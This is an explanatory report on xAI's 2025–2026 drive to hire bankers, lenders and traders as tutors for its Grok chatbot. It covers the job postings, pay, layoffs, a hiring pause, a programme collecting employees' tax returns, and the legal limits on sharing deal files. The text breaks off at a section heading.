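# How xAI recruited finance professionals to train Grok

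## What xAI set out to do and why

xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, spent the early months of 2026 looking for bankers, lenders and traders to help train its chatbot, Grok. The main account of the recruitment is Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026), which came out on 16 March. Its evidence was a series of job postings on xAI's website. Through them the company sought Wall Street bankers, portfolio managers, traders, credit analysts and private credit lenders, and it wanted them to teach Grok to think through financial modelling. A financial model is a set of linked calculations, usually a spreadsheet, that projects the cash flows of a company or a deal.

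Most of the subjects Bloomberg named come from the debt markets. Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds rather than by banks or public bond markets. In leveraged loan syndication, a bank arranges a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt relative to its earnings, then spreads the loan among many lenders. Distressed investors buy the debt of companies in or near default. Mortgage-backed securities are bonds that pay investors out of pools of mortgages. Collateralised loan obligations are similar, but they are backed by pools of company loans and pay some classes of investor before others. Carmen Arroyo, who wrote the story, added that xAI was also hiring specialists in equities and crypto, though much of the recruitment focused on credit.

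Work of this kind is hard for outsiders to check. For example, an early assumption about how fast a borrower's sales will grow affects every later line of the spreadsheet, and a bad assumption can still produce a tidy result. Someone who has built such models for a living is more likely to notice the problem.

Grok dates from November 2023. It is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large collections of examples, and people use it through its own app or inside X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils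 New Logo* (2026). In October, after President Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk said he would rename the company again, to SpaceXSI, as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By mid-November the company was using that name on its website. It did all of its finance recruitment under the name xAI.

xAI was hiring people for its data annotation teams. Data annotation means producing or labelling the examples, rankings, critiques and solutions that developers use to train or test a model. xAI calls a person who does this work for Grok an "AI tutor". In its *AI Tutor* listing for finance specialists, xAI sought people to label text, voice and video, choose problems from their own field, supply detailed solutions and evaluate the model's responses. A credit analyst might ask how much more debt a retailer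 could carry, work out the answer, and then mark where Grok's attempt went wrong.

### The turn to specialist tutors

xAI's emphasis on experts goes back to a reorganisation in September 2025. Data annotation was then the company's largest team, with about 1,500 people, roughly 700 of them added since February, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Many annotators were generalists who might annotate videos one day and work on writing assignments the next.

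On the night of Thursday 11 September, xAI told some of these employees to pause their work and complete a series of tests by the following morning. The instruction reportedly came from Diego Pasini, who workers said had recently become the team's leader. The tests would help decide future roles. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* listed finance among the subjects, along with coding, medicine and the sciences. The tests also covered safety work, audio and video annotation, and Grok's "personality and model behaviour". It is unclear how many people took them, because two outlets relayed the same Business Insider reporting differently. Entrepreneur wrote that more than 200 people completed the tests. Outlook Business wrote that more than 200 acknowledged the message with a check-mark emoji, which is weak evidence that they finished the tests, and that over 100 replied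 with questions and concerns.

The layoffs came on the evening of Friday, 12 September, the date given in Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* quoted the email to staff, in which xAI said that it would expand its team of specialist tutors faster and that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The laid-off tutors lost access to company systems at once, but xAI would pay them until the end of their contracts or 30 November. Business Insider put the number laid off at 500 or more, about a third of the team. That fits the membership of the annotators' main Slack channel, which fell from more than 1,500 on Friday afternoon to just over 1,000 by the evening. It was still falling, so the final total may have been somewhat higher.

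On 13 September xAI posted on X, "We will immediately surge our Specialist AI tutor team by 10x!" It listed finance among the fields in which it was hiring, alongside science and engineering, medicine and safety. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025) noted that xAI referred to this post when asked for comment. xAI itself therefore announced the change of strategy, while the size of the layoffs rests on Business Insider's reporting. xAI did not say how many specialist tutors it already had, so the pledge doesn't show how many it planned to hire. Entrepreneur counted 13 open tutor positions on xAI's website at the time.

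### When the finance recruitment began

Bloomberg described the finance drive in March 2026, but xAI had been advertising the jobs since at least the start of February and had been looking for finance tutors of some kind for at least six months.

The earlier wave of coverage came from the crypto press. DL News' *Elon Musk’s xAi dives into crypto, tradfi amid $1tn merger with SpaceX* reported over a dozen crypto and traditional finance roles on xAI's website. A copy on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC is dated 3 February 2026, the day after SpaceX announced the merger. A day later, The Daily Hodl's *Elon Musk’s xAI Hunts for Crypto Expert* (2026) described the crypto post in more detail. The roles DL News reported covered equity, fixed income (bonds and other debt), crypto, quantitative trading (using mathematical models to choose trades) and private credit. xAI was therefore already advertising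 for private credit, which gave Bloomberg's story much of its interest, almost six weeks before that story appeared.

Business Insider also covered the search for investment bankers in *Grok's new recruits?*, apparently before Bloomberg did, though the exact date is uncertain. The roles it described were in mergers and acquisitions, debt capital markets and equity capital markets. The last two are the parts of a bank that help companies raise money by selling bonds and shares. Jeffrey Weichsel, who identified himself on LinkedIn as a member of xAI's program staff, had publicised the hiring in a post on X.

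The finance specialist listing is undated, but an index copy dates from 3 September 2025, nine days before the layoffs. Its maximum pay of $65 an hour, compared with $100 in the 2026 postings, also suggests that it is older than they are. xAI therefore seems to have been seeking finance tutors already when it decided to cut the generalists, and the reorganisation seems to have expanded that existing work.

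At least one of the xAI advertisements reported as news in March 2026 was partly reused from a 2025 listing. That month, Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok* quoted a then-current posting on how tutors teach the company's models "how people approach issues and discussions in finance". The same words appear in the 2025 listing.

Between the two dates, xAI nonetheless moved from seeking people who knew finance in general to seeking people who had done specific jobs in it. The older listing described a single kind of finance specialist, who could come from equities, commodities, real estate, fixed income, foreign exchange, derivatives or accounting. Financial modelling was one of several areas in which that person might choose problems. By February 2026 the company had split the field into separate roles, and by March it was asking for knowledge of particular parts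 of the credit market.

### Why finance

xAI had fairly clear commercial reasons to train Grok in finance. It had raised more than $42 billion from investors by March 2026 but was short of business customers. Arroyo wrote that people in the industry generally saw it as lagging its competitors in signing them up, and that much of its revenue to date had come from deals with Musk's other companies, including Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic were already offering tools for market analysis and investment memos. A chatbot that could handle a lender's spreadsheet would give xAI something to sell to banks and funds that had no connection with Musk.

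Finance may also have looked attractive because xAI was behind on coding, as Musk had admitted at a conference. Arroyo noted that coding had been a key source of revenue for both rivals. xAI had also already recruited accountants to help train Grok, and Musk had afterwards promoted the chatbot's ability to "help with your taxes". The finance roles would extend this approach from household taxes to professional work.

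xAI was under considerable strain at the time. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, wrote that nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had left since 2024. Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do anything a white-collar worker can, had reportedly gone on hold days before. The private credit and trading roles were on the website well before that pause, which suggests that the finance drive was not meant to replace Macrohard with a narrower effort that took on one profession at a time.

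The other motive is technical. At a staff meeting in February 2026, Pasini, who was still leading the tutors, told employees, "One of the bottlenecks is training data." Grok relies heavily on data from X, according to Arroyo. X probably contains plenty of opinion about markets but few worked models of a leveraged loan, which experts could supply. But in the remarks that became public, Pasini was talking about training data in general, not finance in particular.

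The commercial explanation calls for the same caution. Reporters, not xAI, linked the job postings to the shortage of customers, though the link is plausible. In its September post, xAI said its purpose was to build "truth-seeking AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), and its finance listing refers only to advancing the company's mission. xAI did not immediately respond when DL News asked about its ambitions in crypto.

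The company's conduct over the next two months makes it more plausible. Four days after the first report, Bloomberg's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI was placing engineers in prospective corporate clients' offices. One result was an agreement with the payments company Shift4, which planned to replace ChatGPT with Grok but keep Anthropic's Claude for coding. In May, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Races to Get Wall Street Firms to Use Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Apollo Global Management, Morgan Stanley and Valor Equity Partners had begun using Grok. It described this as part of a push to raise revenue before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Apollo is one of the largest investors in private credit, the market for which xAI had been recruiting. Yet the new customers were less independent of Musk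 than the strategy seemed to require. Shift4's founder, Jared Isaacman, is a Musk ally, and the Wall Street firms had ties to Musk's businesses.

### How many experts xAI hired

The number of finance professionals who took these jobs is unknown. A job posting indicates that a company wants to hire and which skills it wants, but it is a poor guide to how many people the company hires. One posting can lead to fifty hires or none, and it can stay online long after the company has stopped reading applications. The "over a dozen" roles that DL News found in February and the 13 openings from the previous September are counts of postings, not hires.

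The closest thing to a headcount comes from June 2026, when Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the human data team included "hundreds of experts" on subjects from finance to science. There is no separate figure for finance. It is also unclear whether xAI kept its promise of a tenfold increase. A total of 500 would have met that promise if xAI had 50 specialists in September 2025, but would have fallen far short if it had 200. "Hundreds" suggests fewer people than the thousand or so who remained in the annotators' Slack channel on the night of the layoffs, although that channel may have included staff who would not count as experts.

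By then xAI had paused hiring specialists for Grok, as Miller (2026) reported on 3 June in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*.

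## Recruiting the finance experts and keeping the team together

Before it paused hiring, xAI had advertised at least ten different jobs for finance professionals. Copies of most of the postings remain on the job boards of investors such as Duke Capital Partners and 8VC, which list vacancies at companies they have backed. The earliest date on these copies is 31 January 2026, two days before SpaceX announced the merger.

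The duties are much the same in every posting, and fairly vague. The postings differ mainly in the subjects they cover and the professional backgrounds they call for. Besides the labelling and problem-solving described in the older finance listing, tutors would work with technical staff to develop new training tasks and improve annotation tools. xAI preferred candidates who had taught or mentored others and were comfortable recording audio or video.

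### The jobs xAI advertised

Three of the jobs were for investment bankers. One version of xAI's *Investment Banking Expert* posting for mergers and acquisitions listed subjects including deal structuring, due diligence (checking a company's accounts and contracts before buying it) and fairness opinions (formal judgements that a price is fair to shareholders). It also listed three ways of valuing a company: estimating what its future cash is worth today (discounted cash flow analysis), comparing it with similar listed companies, and looking at the prices paid in past takeovers. Applicants needed professional experience in mergers, at any level from analyst to director.

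xAI's *Investment Banking Expert* posting for debt capital markets covers bond sales, syndicated loans and refinancing. It also covers the drafting of covenants, the conditions in a loan agreement, such as a ceiling on debt relative to earnings. A more specialised item is the liability management exercise, in which a borrower exchanges, buys back or renegotiates debt that it already has. For equity capital markets, xAI's *Investment Banking Expert* (2026) posting covers companies' first sales of shares to the public and their later ones. The work there includes writing the prospectus and bookbuilding, in which a bank collects investors' orders to help set the price. For both jobs xAI again accepted anyone from analyst to director, provided they had worked in the market concerned.

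xAI's *Finance Expert* (2026) posting for private credit covers every stage of a loan, from underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) through negotiating covenants, valuing collateral and monitoring borrowers to investing in distressed debt. xAI wanted people from direct lending funds, credit-focused private equity firms, specialty lenders or business development companies, which are American funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses.

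Credit analysis was a separate but overlapping job. xAI's *Finance Expert* posting for credit analysts focuses on reading financial statements, projecting cash flows, checking whether a borrower complies with its covenants and estimating how much debt a company can carry. Candidates could come from a wider range of employers, including commercial banks, rating agencies, insurers and the credit departments of ordinary companies.

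Structured finance, which turns pools of loans into securities, is probably the most technical of the debt jobs. xAI's *Finance Expert* (2026) posting for this field includes modelling the "waterfall", the order in which cash from the pool reaches each class of investor, and valuing the separate classes. It also covers leveraged loans and project finance, which is lending against the future income of a project such as a power station. xAI wanted people who had designed, traded, rated or managed such products.

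Most of the subjects Bloomberg singled out in March come from these postings. Distressed investing is part of the private credit job, and leveraged loans, mortgage-backed securities and collateralised loan obligations belong to structured finance. Four of the ten jobs deal mainly with debt, which supports Bloomberg's observation that much of the tutor hiring focused on credit.

xAI set more formal requirements for roles in risk, quantitative trading and crypto. It asked for a master's degree or PhD in a quantitative subject, or equivalent professional experience. It also described the work in more detail, saying that tutors would rank and criticise Grok's answers, write out mathematical derivations and sometimes explain their methods aloud.

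The problems in xAI's *Finance Expert* (2026) posting for risk include estimating the probability that a borrower will default, testing how a bank would fare in a crisis, and calculating value at risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, perhaps one day in a hundred. Applicants also had to know the data sources that risk managers use, and xAI preferred those who knew the rules on how much capital banks must hold.

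xAI's *Finance Expert* (2026) posting for quantitative trading covers strategies such as statistical arbitrage, which bets that prices that have tended to move together will do so again, and algorithms that carry out large orders cheaply. The crypto posting applies similar methods to digital assets, where a trader can also study the transactions recorded on a public blockchain. xAI was unusually relaxed about one thing here: it counted Twitter threads and newsletters as relevant teaching experience.

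The tenth job, equity research, involves analysing listed companies for investors. An older version of xAI's *Finance Expert* posting for this job describes financial analysis in general, including currencies, options and crypto. The later version is much closer to what an equity analyst does, covering earnings forecasts, company valuations and the reports in which analysts recommend buying or selling a share. xAI asked for at least two years' experience and responsibility for covering a sector, and it wanted the recruit to help build "training environments that mimic the real-world".

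That two-year minimum is the only one in the postings for the ten jobs. A banker or lender in their first year could have met the written requirements for the mergers or private credit jobs. xAI may have been stricter when it chose among applicants, but the postings do not show that it insisted on veterans.

xAI also kept advertising its older, general finance tutor job. Entrepreneur reported in March that this required at least a master's degree. In a June copy of xAI's *Finance Expert* advertisement on the job site Monster, however, professional experience as an investment analyst is an acceptable substitute. That matters because plenty of capable analysts have no postgraduate degree.

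### A mergers posting with a legal interview

A different copy of xAI's *Investment Banking Expert* posting for mergers, on the Duke Capital Partners board, describes a "sell-side" specialist and has little to do with mergers. Sell-side specialists work at banks or brokers that sell securities and advice, as opposed to funds that buy them. Investment bankers, traders, salespeople, compliance officers and operations staff could all apply. Candidates would discuss their "legal and compliance expertise" at interview, then complete a take-home exercise on legal or compliance data.

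xAI more likely copied the legal interview into the posting by mistake than because it wanted bankers who knew the rules, although regulatory compliance is one of the posting's subjects. xAI's *AI Sell-Side Finance Tutor* posting, in a copy from October 2025, has almost the same text and the same legal interview, so xAI probably put a new title on an old advertisement. The interview passage also appears in xAI's older equity research posting, which doesn't list compliance among the duties. The passage may have come from an advertisement for legal tutors.

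The posting is therefore poor evidence that xAI tested bankers on the law. It suggests that the company put its advertisements together quickly, and that an early job title may reveal little about the actual work. The version with real merger duties has no interview section and seems to have replaced the sell-side version.

The outline of the interviews may still be accurate. xAI asked applicants for a CV and a "statement of exceptional work", then held a 15-minute phone call with those it liked. Candidates who passed would have a technical interview, do the take-home exercise and meet the wider team. xAI aimed to finish these stages within a week. This would be a reasonable way to choose ten people, but it would take a lot of staff time with thousands of applicants.

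### What the work paid

xAI offered between $45 and $100 an hour for all ten jobs. What this comes to over a year depends on how many hours it paid for. Most of the early postings set a working day of 9:00 to 5:30, which is 8.5 hours, and Business Insider put the annual equivalent at $99,450 to $221,000, which assumes 260 such days. If the day includes an unpaid half-hour for lunch, the range falls to $93,600 to $208,000, the figures on one job site's copy of xAI's *AI Sell-Side Finance Tutor* listing. The postings do not specify whether breaks are paid. Later ones also allowed for contractors, who might average ten hours a week.

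| Working pattern | Hours a year | At $45 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.5 paid hours a day, 260 days | 2,210 | $99,450 | $221,000 |
| 8 paid hours a day, 260 days | 2,080 | $93,600 | $208,000 |
| Contractor, 10 hours a week, 52 weeks | 520 | $23,400 | $52,000 |

These are gross figures for tutors in the United States who work, or receive holiday pay, every week of the year. xAI did not publish its rates for other countries.

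First-year analysts, the most junior investment bankers, earned average base pay of more than $110,000 in 2024, plus bonuses of roughly 50%, according to Business Insider, for a total of about $165,000. A tutor paid for eight hours a day would need around $79 an hour to match that. This is well into the upper half of xAI's range, and the postings mention no bonus.

Junior bankers often work very long weeks, which changes the comparison when pay is measured by the hour. An analyst who earns $165,000 for 70 hours a week over 50 weeks makes about $47 an hour, close to xAI's minimum. A young banker could therefore earn less per year at xAI but more per hour. This is unlikely to be true for a director in a mergers team, who would normally earn far more than $221,000 and would give up a large part of that income.

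Full-time tutoring would therefore mostly suit junior bankers who want shorter days and people who have left the industry, perhaps to raise children, study or retire early. It might also appeal to someone between jobs. Bloomberg noted in March that investors were asking private credit funds for their money back. If some funds were cutting staff as a result, xAI may have found experienced lenders easier to recruit than usual.

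Contract work would suit a different group, such as consultants and retired bankers who want extra income. It would be harder for employed bankers, even at ten hours a week, because many banks restrict outside work and few would want their staff to train a product that might compete with them or expose their methods.

xAI's other conditions narrowed the field. It would not sponsor visas, which ruled out many foreign professionals already working in the United States. It could not hire people living in Wyoming or Illinois. Losing Wyoming probably cost it very little, but Illinois includes Chicago, one of the world's main centres for derivatives trading. Under the early postings, new tutors also had to keep Pacific time for their first two weeks, so a recruit in London would have worked from 5pm until 1:30 in the morning.

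### Employees or outside contractors

xAI built its tutoring team largely through its own recruitment. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) contrasted this with the usual practice of its rivals, which rely heavily on contractors from third-party firms.

Employing experts gives a company more control over how they work. xAI warned applicants that instructions would change as projects developed, and someone who works on a project every day can keep up more easily than someone who logs in twice a week. A full-time credit analyst also sees enough of Grok's answers to notice recurring mistakes. If the chatbot keeps leaving fees out of the cost of a loan, the analyst can tell the engineers and write problems that target the mistake.

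Confidentiality is another advantage. An outside contractor may work for two AI companies in the same month. The firm that supplies contractors to both can also infer, from the kinds of expert each client requests, where that client thinks its model is weak.

Contractors are more useful when demand is uneven. Suppose xAI wanted 300 worked problems on loan covenants, and each took five hours to write. One employee would need almost nine months to finish them. Thirty contractors working ten hours a week would need five weeks, after which xAI could stop paying them. The problems would also draw on thirty people's experience of lending, although someone would have to make their spreadsheet layouts consistent.

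A supplier can also take over most of the recruiting, including advertising, checking credentials and running payroll. It charges for this, and the client depends on the supplier's standards. But a company that employs its experts directly has to do this work itself, and recruitment was a weak point for xAI.

By the spring of 2026 xAI was combining the two approaches. A copy of its *Investment Banking Expert* posting for mergers, dated 11 March, offered full-time, part-time and contractor positions. Contractors could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in the world, subject to legal and time-zone limits. xAI expected most projects to need at least ten hours a week but did not require it. Letting contractors set their hours may be partly a legal precaution, since US law treats an employer's control over a worker's schedule as one sign that the worker is an employee.

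xAI somewhat blurred the distinction in its later equity research posting, which described the recruit as an "in-house subject matter expert" while offering the same contractor option. Using contractors gave xAI more flexibility over pay and hours, but because it was advertising for them itself, it did not necessarily avoid the work of finding and screening people.

### How OpenAI recruited bankers

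OpenAI used contractors for similar work. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company's Project Mercury had brought in more than 100 former investment bankers to help train its AI to build financial models. They earned $150 an hour for writing prompts and building models of transactions such as restructurings and share offerings.

That rate was 50% above xAI's maximum, but OpenAI's approach did not necessarily cost more overall, because a company can pay a contractor only for the hours it needs and usually provides no health insurance or pension contributions. For a former banker with a few free hours a week, though, OpenAI's offer was clearly better. If the same people were considering both companies, xAI would have had trouble attracting the most sought-after of them with pay alone.

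The selection process was also different. Applicants to Project Mercury reportedly had a chatbot interview of about 20 minutes, then took tests on financial statements and modelling, and dealt with hardly any human staff. This system can handle many applicants at little extra cost, but a polished candidate might do well in an automated interview without having much judgement about real deals, so the modelling test is particularly important.

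Hale (2026), in *OpenAI is looking for a 'Subject Matter Expert in Investment Banking'*, reported in July that OpenAI, too, wanted to hire a finance expert. The job paid $200,000 a year, or about $96 an hour over 2,080 hours, which is near the top of xAI's range. But this person would help identify valuable uses of AI in finance and decide which banking problems OpenAI should work on, while xAI's tutors mainly produced and checked data. The OpenAI role better suits an employee because it requires continuing knowledge of the company's plans.

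### Layoffs and departures

xAI was recruiting bankers while it was losing staff elsewhere. After the cuts to generalist tutors in September 2025, the company made further layoffs in early March 2026, and these extended beyond the team that trained Grok. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, described them in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, which gave no figure for the number of finance tutors affected, if there were any. The mergers posting of 11 March shows that xAI was still advertising for bankers at about the same time.

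The training team then lost two senior people. Jack Schwaiger, who oversaw training in medicine, law, science and engineering, left in April. Jeffrey Weichsel, who led the finance training and had publicised the search for investment bankers, also left, after more than a year at the company. Bhowmik did not say when Weichsel left, but it must have been before the report of 3 June.

Weichsel's exit could have affected the finance work more than the layoffs did. Experts often disagree about what makes a good financial model, so someone has to decide which assumptions are acceptable and how severely to penalize mistakes. If a new leader changes those standards, Grok may learn different things from data produced before and after the change. There is no public evidence that this happened at xAI, and it is unclear who took over Weichsel's responsibilities.

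### The June pause

The pause reported on 3 June affected finance, law, science and engineering, and creative fields. People with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that the human resources department had received so many applications that it was struggling to process new candidates, as Bhowmik reported. They did not expect the pause to be permanent.

This explanation is plausible because xAI was advertising many specialised jobs at once, and a recruiter cannot easily tell a strong structured finance résumé from a mediocre one without a specialist's help. Musk may also have added to the recruiters' work in March, when he said he was reconsidering applications that xAI had rejected, according to Entrepreneur.

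But it comes from unnamed sources, and other pressures may have contributed. Miller's headline that day described the freeze as "amid regulatory pressure", without calling regulation the cause. The departures of Schwaiger and Weichsel would also have given xAI a reason to wait, since new tutors need someone to train and supervise them. Bloomberg Law thought the pause might mark a shift in how xAI develops its technology.

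If the sources were right, xAI had plenty of applicants for its tutoring jobs as a whole, but that is weak evidence about the finance roles. A posting for a comedy tutor could bring in thousands of applications while very few people applied to teach Grok about collateralised loan obligations. The number of applicants is also a poor guide to their quality, especially for remote jobs open to people around the world.

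The pause did not end the finance work. Bloomberg reported that an internal note of 8 June still listed finance among the human data team's subjects. The note also announced that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, would take over the team from Diego Pasini. Garabedian had been at SpaceX since 2021. Pasini, whom Bloomberg had described in March as a recent high school graduate, had been at xAI for a year and a half.

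Within about two months, the tutors had lost their overall leader and the heads of two major subject groups. Garabedian's appointment fits SpaceX's wider reorganisation of xAI after the merger and may have been meant to improve how the team was run. As an experienced engineer, he could probably help with a hiring backlog, but it is less clear that he could replace Weichsel's knowledge of the finance projects. He would have needed specialists to judge the tutors' work.

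### Whether hiring resumed

xAI was looking for tutors again almost immediately, at least for some kinds of work. On 8 June, five days after news of the pause, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported that the company was seeking tutors for Chinese. This need not contradict the earlier report, which concerned professionals with specialised skills. xAI may have stopped hiring bankers and scientists while continuing to look for people with particular languages.

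The evidence for finance is harder to interpret. A copy of xAI's general finance advertisement on Monster, stored on 11 June, is labelled "posted 3 days ago", which would mean it was posted after the pause began. But job sites often renew old advertisements automatically, so the label may only mean that nobody had taken this one down.

Among the specialised postings, the credit analyst job was already closed in a copy from May, before the reported pause, and the debt capital markets job had closed by August. The private credit posting carried no closing notice on 29 May. Closing notices are hard to interpret because xAI sometimes replaced one version of an advertisement with another. xAI closed the sell-side version of the mergers posting, for instance, but kept looking for mergers bankers under the later text. A closed posting could also mean that xAI had hired enough people.

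By September, xAI was again advertising for at least some subject specialists. It posted a humanities tutor job on 4 September, at $35 to $75 an hour, and a copy of the posting from 25 October shows the job still open. That copy uses the name SpaceXSI, which Musk announced only in October, so the company must have updated the text after posting it. The update makes the posting more likely to have been a live vacancy than a forgotten page, although a company can also change its name across all its postings at once.

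In September the job aggregator Jobgether carried an undated copy of xAI's *Finance Expert* listing that used the name SpaceXAI, which the company adopted in July. The original was therefore probably still on the company's own site after the June pause. But the listing was for the general finance job, with much the same text as in 2025, so it does not show that xAI was again interviewing private credit lenders or investment bankers, or that it was hiring any.

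xAI had probably resumed some specialist recruitment by September, but it remains uncertain whether this included finance. The next reported cuts do not resolve the question because they affected a different part of the company. In November, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and video, had lost their jobs.

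## Obtaining financial documents to train on

The experts xAI hired also needed documents to work from. To decide whether a company can repay a loan, a lender reads the company's accounts, its loan agreement and usually its managers' forecasts, and the decision often depends on small details. Suppose a company has $120 million of debt and reports annual earnings of $20 million. If a covenant in its loan agreement limits debt to five times earnings, the company appears to have broken it, because its debt is six times earnings. But the agreement may let the company add one-off costs back to earnings, such as $5 million spent on closing a factory. Earnings are then $25 million, debt is 4.8 times earnings, and the company has complied. A chatbot trained only on textbook descriptions of covenants could easily miss this adjustment.

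Work on mergers likewise depends on bids and purchase contracts, and tax work depends on wage statements and receipts. xAI has not disclosed which documents its finance tutors used. Much more is known about a separate programme in which xAI collected tax returns from its own staff.

### Where documents can come from

Public filings are the cheapest source. Listed American companies must publish audited accounts and file their most important contracts, which often include loan agreements. Some information on private credit is also public, because many business development companies list each loan they hold, with its interest rate and estimated value. But the borrower's accounts and the lender's spreadsheet usually stay private. Grok's earlier training data may also have included the public documents, along with news of what happened next. If asked whether a retailer that later went bankrupt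 could have repaid its debts in 2019, Grok might base its answer on news of the bankruptcy instead of analysing the accounts.

Experts can avoid this by inventing documents, which expose nobody's secrets. They can plant a particular mistake, such as leaving rent out of a forecast, and know exactly what the right answer is. But invented accounts tend to be too tidy, because experts usually include only the problems they think of. Real accounts have missing months, renamed subsidiaries and totals that don't agree.

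Commercial databases cover thousands of companies in a consistent format. xAI wanted its risk experts to know several of them, including Bloomberg, Refinitiv, Moody's Analytics and S&P Capital IQ. But an analyst's subscription does not normally include the right to train an AI model on the data, so xAI would probably need a separate licence, and the provider could charge a lot for it or refuse. Standardised figures also tend to leave out the contract wording needed to answer questions like the covenant one above.

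Private records shared with consent most closely resemble the documents used in real work. Their main weakness is that they often describe people other than the person who agreed to share them. Volunteers are also rarely a representative sample. For most lending tasks, a sensible compromise would be to start from a public company's accounts and invent the private documents that would accompany them. That doesn't work for personal tax, because almost no personal returns are public.

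### The tax return programme

In March 2026 xAI managers asked employees for their own tax returns to train Grok. People were already asking ChatGPT and Claude about their taxes, and xAI wanted to improve how well Grok handled tax questions before the American filing deadline of 15 April. Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026) revealed the programme on 18 May, drawing on internal chats.

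*Musk's xAI fails to pay staff $420 for giving their tax returns*, a Bloomberg story carried by Accounting Today, describes the terms. Employees who volunteered had to submit a completed return from that year or the year before, with the supporting documents. xAI promised them $420, a marijuana reference that Musk often uses, and early access to X Money, the payments service he is building into X. Soon afterwards, it also promised to pay employees' friends and family for their returns, provided that an accountant, not AI, had prepared them.

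These conditions make sense for collecting training data, because the supporting documents give Grok a problem to work on and the completed return shows how a professional solved it. xAI probably insisted on an accountant to get better answers and to avoid teaching Grok the mistakes of other chatbots. The Next Web's *Musk's xAI promised employees $420 for their tax data* noted that real filings are hard to license in bulk and impossible to collect from the open web. xAI was also looking into hiring accountants, who have plenty of filings, but American law generally forbids paid preparers to disclose a client's return without permission, so they could not simply have brought their clients' files with them.

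Tax returns from xAI's staff would have been an unrepresentative sample, with many well-paid engineers and probably few farmers or pensioners. Including returns from friends and family would have helped somewhat.

Submitting a tax return meant giving up considerable privacy. The Next Web pointed out that a return can contain a person's salary, address, dependants, financial accounts and Social Security number, and it is unclear what xAI promised about handling this information. The company could have replaced names and Social Security numbers without affecting the arithmetic, but not income, state of residence or the ages of children, which help determine the tax. A joint return also describes a spouse, who may have had no connection with xAI.

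Two months after employees handed over their records, xAI had still not paid them. Some who asked about the money heard that the programme's manager no longer worked there, according to Accounting Today. xAI did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

Cost is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since payments for 500 returns would have come to $210,000, a trivial sum for a company with xAI's funding. The Next Web suspected that the payments had been overlooked while SpaceX was absorbing xAI, and the manager's departure fits that explanation. xAI had also been late with an earlier payment, a 20% bonus that managers promised staff in late 2025 for recording their screens to train Macrohard, the white-collar agent project. It may have paid for the tax returns late too, after May, but neither a later payment nor an explanation from xAI has become public. It is also not known how many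 people took part, or whether Grok ever trained on their returns.

### What a former banker may not hand over

An employee who shares a tax return is mostly giving away their own personal information, but a former banker's old deal files contain other people's confidential information, which the banker usually has no right to share.

Contracts are the most immediate obstacle. A bank that advises on a sale normally promises to keep the client's forecasts, customer lists and negotiating position confidential, and its employees' contracts hold them to that promise, usually even after they leave. The former employer will also claim the spreadsheets and templates that a banker built at work, even if they contain no client's figures. Senior bankers have another reason to be careful, because some of their past bonuses may still be in deferred shares that the bank can cancel if they break their contracts.

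Securities law adds another restriction if the information could move the price of a share or bond. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and an unannounced takeover almost always qualifies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) prohibits trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence to the company, its shareholders or whoever supplied the information. The companion rule, in eCFR's *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, also covers misappropriating such information and then communicating it. A banker who gave xAI the file on a live takeover could therefore be liable without buying any shares, depending on other facts such as whether anybody traded.

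For much of private credit, the contract matters more than the securities rules. Many borrowers are private companies with no traded shares or bonds, so their accounts may be of little use to an insider trader, but they are still confidential. The existence of a takeover stops being inside information once it is public, but the duty to protect the client's forecasts may last for years.

Sharing financial documents with an AI developer carries a particular risk, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A borrower's forecast could, in principle, appear in a model's answer to one of the borrower's competitors.

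Bankers can still share what they know, such as how lenders negotiate a covenant or why buyers distrust a forecast in which growth speeds up every year. Courts generally treat this kind of general skill as the worker's own. It is most likely what xAI wanted when it asked risk experts to be familiar with "internal bank risk systems". The posting doesn't warn against bringing in confidential files, though a company would more naturally put that warning in its contracts or training. A clear warning would have been useful because xAI allowed tutors to work on their own computers, which might still contain old work files.

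### Keeping the structure of a deal

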